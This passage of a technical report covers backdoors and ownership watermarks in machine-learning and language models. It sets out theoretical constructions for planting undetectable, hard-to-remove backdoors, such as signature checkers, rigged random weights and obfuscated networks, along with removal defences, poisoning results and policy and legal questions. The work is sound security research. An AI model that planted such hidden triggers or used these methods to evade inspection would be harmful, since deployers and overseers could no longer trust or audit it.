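However, the measure covers only the images that the owner uses for verification, so it can't rule out that the altered data planted something else. It also requires a correct answer, and a meaningless secret phrase given to a chat model has no correct reply. The nearest equivalent for language models is a scheme like Implicit Fingerprint, whose secret reply is a reasonable answer to an ordinary question.

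### What proof of identity leaves open

Commitments like those in Adi and colleagues' scheme can show that someone chose a set of triggers and replies before a certain date. If the model gives those replies to the triggers, this is strong evidence that the same person planted the mark or had it planted. In the stolen-model case, Acme could produce valid proof like this for a mark in its rival's model. The rival would need an earlier mark or its training records to show who built the model.

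The proof also does not show that the mark is safe. An attacker could publish a commitment to a malicious backdoor in the same way and later give an equally valid proof of authorship.

The proof also can't show that the mark is the only insertion. When Li and colleagues tested watermarked classifiers with a trigger other than the planted one, their statistical test found no sign of a watermark, with p-values of about 0.97 or higher. They included this check to show that the test doesn't support false claims, and it succeeded. But it also shows that a test for one trigger can miss another. Verifying Acme's mark would not rule out a second insertion by Acme, a dishonest employee or a later fine-tuner.

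A developer's reputation is a weak substitute for inspecting the model. Matsuoka rejects a developer's country, organisation or brand as evidence of whether a model contains a backdoor, since the developer is only one of several parties who could have planted it. Someone other than the planter may also use the trigger, so knowing that the owner is honest gives little assurance once the trigger has leaked.

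Sometimes there is no deliberate planter to identify, as when a developer picks up a contamination marker by accident. Other conditional behaviours may arise as side effects of training.

### Consent and other outside information

Consent separates some cases that the other criteria can't. If a customer knows about a password lock, accepts it and holds the password, the lock is a form of licence control. If the owner hides it and later withholds the password to win a dispute, the same lock is sabotage. Likewise, a laboratory consents to a language switch that it plants in its own test model, but not to the same switch when an outsider slips it into the laboratory's data.

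Deciding whose consent counts is difficult because a customer can agree to a watermark in a contract, but the people who use the customer's product usually know nothing about it. Consent to a reply that identifies the model's owner also does not cover the disruption that a leaked trigger could cause, unless the owner has explained that risk.

Dataset watermarks make this problem worse. Someone who trains on a protected dataset without permission has not agreed to the mark, and the dataset's owner may reasonably think the trainer has no right to complain. But people who rely on the resulting classifier have done nothing wrong and had no chance to object. The strictest meaning of "harmless" matters most here, because a payload that gives correct answers protects these people, who were never asked for consent.

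Consent can't replace an assessment of the payload. A customer could knowingly agree to a trigger that makes a hiring tool reject certain applicants, but the behaviour would still be malicious towards those applicants.

The criteria differ in how much an auditor can settle by examining the model:

| Criterion | What the model can show | What needs outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | That a particular input switches the model's behaviour | Why the switch is there, and when someone added it |
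| Payload | What the model does on the prompts tested, once the auditor has the trigger | What the output can do in the system around the model |
| Identity | Whether the model gives the claimed replies | Dated commitments, training records and the model's earlier ownership |
| Consent | Nothing | Contracts, disclosures and a list of the people affected |

An auditor who has only the model can best judge an insertion by its payload, because a clearly harmful reply is a reason to act no matter who planted the insertion. Finding no harmful reply is much weaker evidence, because the auditor may have missed the trigger, and theorists have proved that no efficient search can find certain backdoors.

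## What has been proved about hiding and removing planted behaviour

Experiments test particular backdoors against particular defences, so a better defence can overturn their results. A proof can cover every defence that runs in a reasonable time, including those nobody has invented yet. But it relies on assumptions, which often describe models much simpler than the ones people use.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

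Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

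The definition uses three procedures:

- Train is the honest procedure. It returns a classifier f.
- Backdoor returns a classifier g and a key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a similar input x′ that g puts in a different class.

The backdoor is undetectable if every test A that runs in polynomial time satisfies

|P(A flags g) − P(A flags f)| ≤ negl(λ)

The security parameter λ plays the same role as the length of a cryptographic key. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The term negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or 1 over any other fixed power of λ, as 1/2^λ does. In the black-box version, the test can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, while the white-box version also gives it the architecture and all the weights.

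The black-box result applies to any classifier. The company treats one part of each input as a message and another as a digital signature, and adds a small circuit that checks the signature and overrides the classifier if it is valid. Only someone with the secret signing key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. This holds even for someone who reads the weights, though they might recognise the checking circuit. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist.

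The white-box result is stronger, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. For one type of network, distinguishing the rigged distribution from the proper one is as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum encryption. Even a bank that checked every step of the training would miss the backdoor unless it also checked the source of the random numbers.

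In this white-box backdoor, Activate adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to recover the key. The signature version is non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proved that a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable in a much wider range of networks if the developer obfuscates every network before release. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it works as before but its code is very hard to understand. An honest developer might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

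The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored program gives different outputs on some inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly. The proof gets around this with a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a secret string s of λ bits into 2λ bits that look random:

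1. Add a branch to the honest program that runs only if part of the input, r, satisfies G(r) = z, where z is a truly random string of 2λ bits. G can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings, so almost certainly no input can activate the branch. The program behaves exactly as before, and obfuscation hides the addition.
2. Replace z with G(s). No efficient test can notice the change, but anyone who knows s can now activate the branch.

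For classifiers, a signature check inside the branch makes the backdoor non-replicable. For language models, the trigger has to be hidden in text, and Kalavasis and colleagues assume a way to do this, such as a pattern of deliberate typos. They leave non-replicability for language models as an open problem.

They call their constructions "purely theoretical". A developer would have to convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. Under the theorem, the computation required is polynomial, but it can still be far too large to be practical. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of obfuscation as still impractical and prove white-box undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers without it.

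| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can see | Non-replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Answers only | Yes |
| Rigged random weights | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Everything | No |
| Obfuscated classifier | Any neural network classifier, if developers normally obfuscate | Everything | Yes |
| Obfuscated language model | Any, with a way to hide triggers in text | Everything | Open problem |

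None of these theorems rules out removing the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed a defence that averages the model's outputs over several copies of each input, each with random noise added. It works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The method works only when the correct answers follow a known kind of rule, such as a linear one. The defender can work out the answer to one input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. The attacker can't have corrupted many of those answers, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

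In a small invented example, all arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 100. The correct answer to x is 3x, so the correct answer to 40 is 120, which wraps round to 19. A suspect model g answers every input correctly except 40, where g(40) = 5. The defender knows that the correct answer is some multiple of x, but not which one.

1. Pick a random number u, say 73.
2. Ask the model about 73 and about 40 − 73, which is −33, or 68.
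3. The model answers g(73) = 219, or 17, and g(68) = 204, or 2.
4. Add the answers: 17 + 2 = 19.

The sum is right because 3u + 3(40 − u) = 3 × 40 for any u. Each query, taken separately, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers. The planted answer makes the sum wrong only if u is 0 or 40, which happens 2 times in 101. If the defender repeats the process five times and takes the majority answer, the risk of an error falls below one in 10,000.

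With a single variable, the defender could work out the multiple without this method. The method becomes useful when there are many variables, because learning a linear rule with n variables takes on the order of n labelled examples, while the number of queries the method needs doesn't depend on n.

The defender needs a different procedure when the inputs are ordinary real numbers. If the inputs come from a limited region, x − u may lie outside it, and an attacker who chooses x can influence where it falls. The defender instead picks two random points on a line through x, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. The defender then draws a straight line through the model's answers at those two points and uses it to estimate the value at x, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

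Extending a line magnifies errors. Suppose two points are 8 and 10 units from x, on the same side, and the correct answers there are 21 and 25, so the line through them gives 5 at x. If the first answer is 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, the line gives 5.9 instead. With many variables, random points tend to be far from x, and the basic method's error grows in proportion to the number of variables. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

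### Why the watermark disappears too

The calculation in the worked example is the same whoever planted the answer 5. If the owner had planted it as a watermark, the calculation would still return 19, and the ownership check would fail.

The same conclusion follows from the general definition of secure removal. Let M(g) be the cleaned model that the defender gets from a suspect model g. The method is secure if the task has a "canonical" distribution C of clean models, chosen independently of g, such that for every sufficiently accurate g

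distance(M(g), C) ≤ μ

Here μ is negligible, and the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Now take two accurate models, g₁ with a watermark and g₀ without one. Both cleaned versions are within μ of C, so

distance(M(g₁), M(g₀)) ≤ 2μ

Passing an ownership test is an event, so the probability that the cleaned version of the marked model passes is at most 2μ higher than for the cleaned version of the unmarked one. Passing the test therefore no longer proves ownership. The removal is fully blind because the guarantee covers every accurate model, regardless of who built it or why.

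The method for linear functions of real numbers has a weaker guarantee, that the cleaned answer is within a margin δ of the canonical one. Whoever built the model can still control where the answer falls inside that margin. In principle, these small deviations could hide an owner's watermark or a small bias planted by an attacker.

Defenders can check a model's accuracy on a sample, but they generally have to assume that the correct answers have the required structure. This assumption is reasonable for some scientific or statistical tasks. Nobody has identified a comparable structure in the correct replies of a chat model, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to clean chat models.

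### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a watermark that a thief can't remove, a defence that recognises hostile inputs, or an attack that fools every model trained with a given amount of computing.

The definitions describe games between two players, Alice and Bob. Let ε be the permitted error rate and S the size of the circuit needed to learn the task to that error, which is roughly the amount of computing required. Below, a "small budget" means one that grows more slowly than √S / log S. If learning takes a trillion operations, a small budget is well under a million operations, ignoring constants.

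In the watermark game, Alice has budget S. She trains a classifier f and prepares a set of queries, and Bob receives both and answers the queries. A watermark exists if:

- f has an error rate of at most ε;
- someone with budget S could answer the queries with an error rate of at most 2ε, so an independently trained model can pass as innocent;
- every Bob with a small budget gets more than 2ε of the queries wrong;
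- no Bob with a small budget can tell the queries from ordinary inputs much better than by guessing.

In the defence game, Bob has a budget proportional to S and trains f himself. Alice, with a small budget, studies f and sends queries. An adversarial defence exists if:

- f has an error rate of at most ε;
- Bob raises no alarm when the queries are ordinary inputs;
- whatever Alice sends, either f gets at most 7ε of the queries wrong or Bob raises an alarm.

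In the third game, both players have budget S, and Alice sends queries without seeing any model of Bob's. A transferable attack exists if:

- budget S is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most ε;
- every Bob still gets more than 2ε of the queries wrong;
- no Bob can tell the queries from ordinary inputs much better than by guessing.

The proof turns a successful watermark remover into a defence. Bob trains his own classifier and runs the remover on any queries that arrive. He raises an alarm if the remover detects a test, or if the remover's answers often differ from the classifier's. When no remover is good enough, the queries are a watermark if someone who trains independently could answer them, or a transferable attack if nobody with budget S could.

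Bob's defence screens incoming queries for a model he trained himself. It doesn't repair the weights of a model he got from someone else, so the theorem doesn't imply that every task allows either watermarks or backdoor removal. The three options can also overlap. Głuch and colleagues construct simple tasks that have both a watermark and a defence, although that watermark only withstands thieves with much less computing power than the owner.

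Their watermark also differs from most in use because its queries have to look like ordinary inputs. This rules out keys made of scrambled text, such as those in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*.

### Does an unremovable watermark give attackers an unremovable backdoor?

If someone proved that a watermark was impossible to remove, attackers would seem to gain an unremovable backdoor as well. That inference has three premises:

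1. There is a way to plant a behaviour that no efficient method can remove without ruining the model.
2. The proof holds for any payload.
3. An attacker can carry out every step that the owner can, including any step that needs a secret key.

The first premise holds only in limited forms. As in Adi and colleagues' definition of persistence, "unremovable" can only mean that removal requires more than some set amount of resources. The existing proofs also cover only some removal methods. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. Changing any single weight slightly does not affect the rewritten network's output, so the gradient is zero. A defender would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect, and could use another method to alter many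 weights at once.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* directly tests the symmetry by using one design for both an attack and a watermark. A signature checker runs alongside an ordinary image classifier. In the attack, a message and signature hidden in the pixels make the checker replace the correct class with a wrong one. On ImageNet, this cut accuracy from 80% to 1%. In the watermark, the owner signs 100 pictures of handwritten digits, and a valid signature makes the model return the picture's secret label. The model matched all 100 labels with the signatures and none without them.

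The paper proves that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, because the checker doesn't use the classifier's weights. But the proof assumes that the checker stays in place. A thief with the model's files could delete it, and so could a defender who suspected the attack. The watermark also doesn't carry over to a copy trained on the model's answers. Obfuscation might make the checker harder to remove by blending it into the network, but that would protect an attacker's checker just as well as an owner's.

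| Source | Removal that the proof rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Anything faster than training a new model | The proof assumes that persistent backdoors exist, so they may not |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Gradient descent with any loss | Other changes to the weights |
| *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* | Any change to the classifier alone | Deleting the checker, or copying the model through its answers |
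| Głuch and colleagues | Removal with a small budget, for tasks that have such a watermark | Removal with a larger budget |

Whether the second premise holds depends on the scheme. The signature proof doesn't depend on the payload, so it covers an insult as well as an ownership statement. The watermark defined by Głuch and colleagues guarantees errors on more than a 2ε fraction of the queries, but not on any particular query. That would be enough for an attacker who wanted to make a system unreliable, but not for one who needed a particular loan approved.

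A limit on the payload breaks the symmetry between owner and attacker only if the proof or the mechanism enforces it. An owner's promise to plant nothing harmful doesn't restrict an attacker who uses the same method. When the payload is harmful, a filter on the model's outputs can block the dangerous reply even if the backdoor remains in place, and no theorem about weights rules out this defence.

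Attackers can generate their own keys, so requiring a secret key doesn't break the symmetry either. A signature key does stop outsiders from exploiting someone else's mark. If a signed query leaks, anyone can send it again, but nobody without the key can sign a new one. A leaked secret phrase, by contrast, may work in any prompt.

The third premise fails for attackers who can only poison training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if a backdoor's trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples and is easy to install, then it is computationally feasible for a defender to reconstruct. The proof assumes that the defender can inspect the model and has as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. If training on the attacker's examples teaches a model the rule, then training on the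 defender's examples does too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum modulo 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

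The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule. It doesn't show that a defender can detect or remove the backdoor, and it doesn't provide a way to find representative triggered inputs. It also has little bearing on a watermark with ten unrelated keys, because there is no general rule to learn and the labelled examples would be the keys themselves.

The symmetry therefore holds only for attackers who control the model as an owner does and can rig random numbers or add a signature checker. Benchmark makers supply only data, so they also can't give this kind of cryptographic protection to a contamination marker planted through a test's listed answers.

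## Who may plant, disclose and remove: the policy choices

No known method reliably removes every malicious backdoor and keeps every legitimate mark, so anyone who sanitises a model risks leaving a backdoor in place or erasing a legitimate mark. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the model to use, usually makes the choice, but much of the resulting harm falls on other people.

| Party | What they can gain from sanitising | What they can lose |
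|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Customers who trust the model more | Evidence that a stolen copy is theirs |
| Deployer | A lower risk of a hidden attack | Computing time, some performance, and perhaps a legally required mark on the outputs |
| Benchmark maker | Nothing direct | Evidence that a developer trained on the test |
| Public | Safer products | Reliable benchmark scores, and an easy way to recognise some AI-generated content |

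Thieves benefit too. If routine cleaning often destroys ownership marks, a missing mark no longer looks suspicious.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule is to sanitise when

p × H > V + C

Here p is the probability that the model contains a malicious backdoor, H is the harm the backdoor would do, V is the value of the marks that cleaning would destroy, and C is the value of the performance it would lose. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. The hospital uses a model to summarise patient records, and the hobbyist uses the same model to write stories on a home computer.

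| | Hospital | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a malicious backdoor (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Harm if there is one (H) | $20,000,000 | $500 |
| Expected harm (p × H) | $400,000 | $10 |
| Value of lost marks (V) | $20,000 | $20 |
| Lost performance (C) | $100,000 | $30 |
| Total cost of sanitising (V + C) | $120,000 | $50 |
| Decision | Sanitise | Leave the model alone |

The two sides balance when the probability is (V + C) / H, which is 0.6% for the hospital and 10% for the hobbyist.

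The rule assumes that cleaning always works. If cleaning removes only a fraction r of the backdoors the model might contain, the benefit is r × p × H. With r at 30%, the hospital's benefit falls to $120,000, which only just covers the cost.

Deployers can also reduce H without changing the weights. Suppose the hospital blocks the model from sending data anywhere and has clinicians check its summaries, and this cuts the possible harm by 80%. The expected harm then falls to $80,000, so sanitising is no longer worthwhile. These measures also cost money, but they leave every mark intact.

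The hospital might not apply the rule fairly, because V is mostly the owner's loss. If the expected harm were $110,000, a hospital that counted only its own $100,000 cost would sanitise, even though the total cost is $120,000. But patients would suffer much of the harm from a backdoor, so a hospital that ignored their share would sanitise too rarely.

The probability p is the hardest number to estimate, and a scanner's verdict can mislead. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. To update an estimate, multiply the odds of a backdoor by

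share of backdoored models that get this verdict / share of clean models that get it

For "suspicious", this ratio is 0.2 / 1. It lowers the hospital's 2% probability of a backdoor to about 0.4%, which is below its break-even point, so the verdict would be a reason to leave the model alone even though it sounds like a warning. But five backdoored models are far too few to rely on. If the true share of backdoored models rated "suspicious" were two in five, the probability would be 0.8%, and the hospital should still sanitise.

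### What has settled real disputes

The value of an ownership mark depends on whether it helps the owner win a dispute. Few disputes have become public, and it is not clear that planted marks helped settle any of them.

Nasery and colleagues credit the withdrawal of Llama3-V in 2024 to public scrutiny of the model's replies. The evidence came from behaviour that nobody seems to have planted as a mark. The team behind the original model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, had trained it to read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips, using unpublished images that the team had labelled itself. Llama3-V could also read these characters, and made similar mistakes. The team also pointed to matching code with renamed variables.

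The leak of miqu-1-70b is a less clear case. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral offered online, and Mistral's chief executive then publicly settled the question of the model's origin by confirming the leak. He described the leaked copy as watermarked, but didn't say what kind of mark it was or whether it had helped to identify the customer.

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because the two models' weights had similar statistical patterns. Huawei denied it, and the dispute remained unresolved. A similarity score is weak evidence unless people know how high unrelated models can score.

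Owners may use planted marks in private negotiations that never become public, so these cases don't show that the marks are worthless. Tracing a leak like miqu to one customer may also require planted marks. If several customers receive the same model, all the copies have the same intrinsic fingerprint, so only a different mark in each copy can show who leaked it.

### Five ways to treat legitimate marks

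The simplest policy is to remove everything. The deployer doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, and attackers gain nothing by disguising a backdoor as a watermark. But the deployer may destroy useful evidence and still miss a well-hidden backdoor. Keeping an untouched copy of the original download would help preserve the evidence, because an owner with a complaint could test that copy. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is cheap to store. Thieves wouldn't keep such a copy, but they have reason to remove marks under any policy.

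A second policy would exempt marks that owners declare in a registry or place in escrow, where a third party holds the triggers and replies and reveals them only under agreed conditions. Attackers could register backdoors too, and a registry that exempted whole models would protect them. The registry would also hold many owners' secrets, so one break-in could expose them all.

A well-designed registry would exempt only specific trigger-reply pairs, after testing what each one does. It could refuse any reply that another program might act on, such as a web address or a command. Owners could deposit some of their triggers and keep the rest private, which would limit the damage from a leak. This policy depends on protecting chosen pairs during cleaning, which is untested.

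A rule could also require owners to disclose that a mark exists, but not its trigger. In a notice published with the model, the owner could state that the mark's reply is a short sentence naming the company, and include a dated commitment to the secret contents. Deployers would know whom to contact before cleaning the model, and customers could decide whether to accept the mark.

Such a notice could alert some thieves, which may worry owners, but a careful thief would assume that a stolen model is marked anyway. More seriously, an attacker could publish a false notice and dismiss any suspicious finding as the declared watermark. If the notice describes the reply that the watermark's trigger produces, it wouldn't cover a trigger that produces anything else.

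In their work on beneficial backdoors, Li and colleagues argue that intent and governance determine whether a planted behaviour is a threat, and they describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent. Full transparency suits a trigger that switches on a safety mode. An ownership trigger has to stay secret, so a reasonable compromise is to disclose only that it exists. This takes little effort and works alongside any of the other policies.

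Owners could also re-embed their marks after the deployer has cleaned the model. But the deployer, having just removed one stranger's hidden behaviour, would have to accept another that they can't inspect. A contract could make the owner liable for anything else they add, or an independent party could plant the mark for them. Neither arrangement is practical for an open-weight model with thousands of anonymous users. Re-embedding suits a small group of customers under contract, whose copies the owner most needs to tell apart.

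The fifth policy is to replace planted marks with signed files, training records and intrinsic fingerprints, so backdoor defences would have no benign trigger to remove. Whether this protects owners enough depends on what each kind of evidence can prove.

### What signatures and records can prove

To sign a model, a developer computes a hash of the weight file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that their copy is the file the developer signed.

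Signing a model file's hash protects people who download the model against later tampering. Tanveer planted a trigger in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights, which took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token was the same as the original's at every position tested. Comparing the file's hash with the signed one would reveal the change immediately. But a developer can sign a model that already contains a backdoor, and as Tanveer points out, checking where a file came from doesn't establish how the model behaves.

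Signatures also don't help an owner recognise a stolen model that has been altered. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and the owner can't tell from the mismatch where the altered copy came from. A copy that an honest customer has fine-tuned or sanitised fails the same check. If the thief serves the model behind an interface, the owner has no file to check.

Training records are more useful in a dispute over who built a model. They include logs, details of the training data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A thief who has only the finished weights would struggle to invent a convincing training history. But the records don't show that two models are related, so the owner needs other evidence for that.

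Intrinsic fingerprints can provide evidence of a model's origin, especially if the owner can compare the weights. They are less dependable when the owner can only query the model through an interface, because the host can refuse queries that look strange. A court could order the host to hand over the weights, but the owner would first need enough evidence to justify the order.

Signatures, records and intrinsic fingerprints together could therefore replace planted marks in many open-weight models, where the owner mainly wants to show which model a copy came from. They are a poorer replacement when the owner can only query the copy or needs to identify the customer who leaked it.

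### What the law protects

Most of the rules on removing marks cover marks in outputs, such as a hidden label in a generated image. None of the rules discussed here expressly protects an ownership mark in a model's weights.

#### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable way. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that the duty concerns the content's artificial origin, not who created it.

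Open-source systems that generate content, such as a complete chatbot, have to mark their outputs. Someone who publishes only a model's weights does not have to comply, because the guidelines treat a model as a component. The Commission still encourages developers to build marking into their models. A company that builds a product on those weights is responsible for marking its outputs, even if it relies on the model developer's technology. If the company sanitises a model that has a text watermark trained into its weights, it should check that the watermark still works or add another.

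The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to JD Supra's summary, *EU AI Act*, the first draft suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training. The final code only encourages model developers to support watermarking, and it describes "model watermarking" as something done while the system generates content. Anyone running the weights with different software could leave out that step.

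The final code also requires signatories to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, which are labels stored in a content file. For open-source releases, a note in the documentation is enough. The code makes exceptions for legitimate processing, including security audits and research. Signatories also may not offer or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks on AI-generated content. This ban probably doesn't cover a backdoor defence that weakens a text watermark by accident, because the defence has a different purpose.

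The code requires signatories to test whether marks survive changes to the content, such as cropping an image or paraphrasing text, but doesn't specifically require tests for changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or pruning. Signatories must retest their marking regularly, however, and it would be sensible to do so after sanitising a model.

#### California

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio. It doesn't require them in text, so it doesn't cover most of the language-model watermarks discussed here. It could affect an image generator with a mark trained into its weights.

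California changed licensees' duties on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the new procedure. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report what it did. If the licensee does neither or fails to report, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. Providers don't have to monitor their licensees.

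This procedure is more lenient than the previous version, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, which required the provider to revoke the licence within 96 hours. A company that disabled the disclosures while removing a backdoor now has a chance to repair them. The procedure depends on whether the modified system complies, so a good reason for modifying it doesn't appear to excuse noncompliance.

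Mayer Brown (2025) describes an amendment that extends duties to download sites. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer Californians the source code or weights of generative AI systems must not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures. A site could therefore have to withdraw a sanitised image generator after learning that its disclosures no longer work.

#### Copyright law and other rules

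Section 1202 of US copyright law comes closest to protecting marks in weights. It prohibits intentionally removing "copyright management information" without permission while knowing, or having reason to know, that this will enable or conceal infringement. The term covers details such as the copyright owner's name and the conditions of use, when these accompany copies of a work. Statutory damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

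An owner who relied on this section would face at least three difficulties. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled. A court might also decide that a name that appears only in response to a secret trigger doesn't accompany the copy in the required sense, whereas a name in the licence file more plainly does. The owner must also prove intent. A thief who strips a mark to hide a theft might meet that test, but a deployer who unknowingly removes it with a blind defence probably would not.

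The same section prohibits knowingly supplying false copyright information to enable or conceal infringement. That could apply to a thief who plants their own ownership reply in a stolen model, though the first two difficulties would remain.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. They forbid people from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing these labels, or providing tools for doing so. Like the European and Californian rules, the measures protect labels on content.

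The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Its suggested responses to backdoors include reconstructing triggers, pruning and fine-tuning. The taxonomy is technical guidance with no legal force, so following it doesn't give a deployer permission to remove an owner's mark.

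These rules don't specify whether a deployer may remove an ownership mark while looking for a backdoor, whether an owner must tell customers about the mark, or who is liable if a leaked trigger disrupts a customer's system. They also don't cover contamination markers. Contracts can settle some of these questions for paying customers, but they can't bind someone who steals the model. One reasonable term would forbid deliberate removal of the mark but allow security cleaning, provided the customer keeps the original file.

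### Certifying and recording contamination markers

Benchmark makers who plant contamination markers create a behaviour in other people's models without their consent. The behaviour is usually trivial, such as choosing option C, but it can matter in some subjects. If a medical test lists the wrong drug dose as the answer to a triggered question, a model that trains on it might repeat that dose elsewhere. Some of DyePack's triggers are ordinary phrases that a user could type by chance. More unusual phrases would reduce that risk but be easier for a cheating developer to find and delete.

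Benchmark makers shouldn't certify their own markers, since they want the markers to be hard to remove. Model developers shouldn't do it either, because they would learn the triggers. A better choice would be an independent evaluator that neither sells models nor publishes the benchmark. Before the test is released, the evaluator could:

1. Train a small model on the marked test and check that its ordinary performance hasn't fallen.
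2. Try the triggers in everyday prompts, to see whether the planted answers appear outside the test format.
3. Reject planted answers that could hurt someone who believed them.
4. Store a dated commitment to the triggers and target answers.

The third check matters most because it doesn't depend on a small model behaving like a large one. Certifying every academic benchmark could be too expensive, but an evaluator could instead approve a standard design once and let benchmark makers reuse it. For example, the design could be multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects, with triggers from a tested list.

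Developers should record the results of marker tests before sanitising a model, because the cleaning could erase evidence of contamination. They usually don't know the secret targets, so they can't run the marker tests alone. They can save a copy of the unsanitised model, publish its hash, and let the evaluator test both versions. If all eight triggers are active in the saved copy but only one in the cleaned model, the model almost certainly trained on the benchmark questions, and its score remains doubtful until it also does well on reworded ones.

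Developers have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. Leaderboards could give them a reason by listing a score only if the evaluator has tested both the sanitised and unsanitised versions of the model. A dishonest developer could submit a different, uncontaminated model as the "unsanitised" version, but the evaluator could check for this by comparing the weights. Light sanitisation should leave the two versions much closer to each other than separately trained models would be, though this check is weaker after distillation or heavy retraining.

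The saved copy should also predate reinforcement learning, because Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can hide signs of contamination. A copy made just before a backdoor defence may therefore be too late. Developers already save checkpoints throughout training, so keeping one from before reinforcement learning would add little cost.
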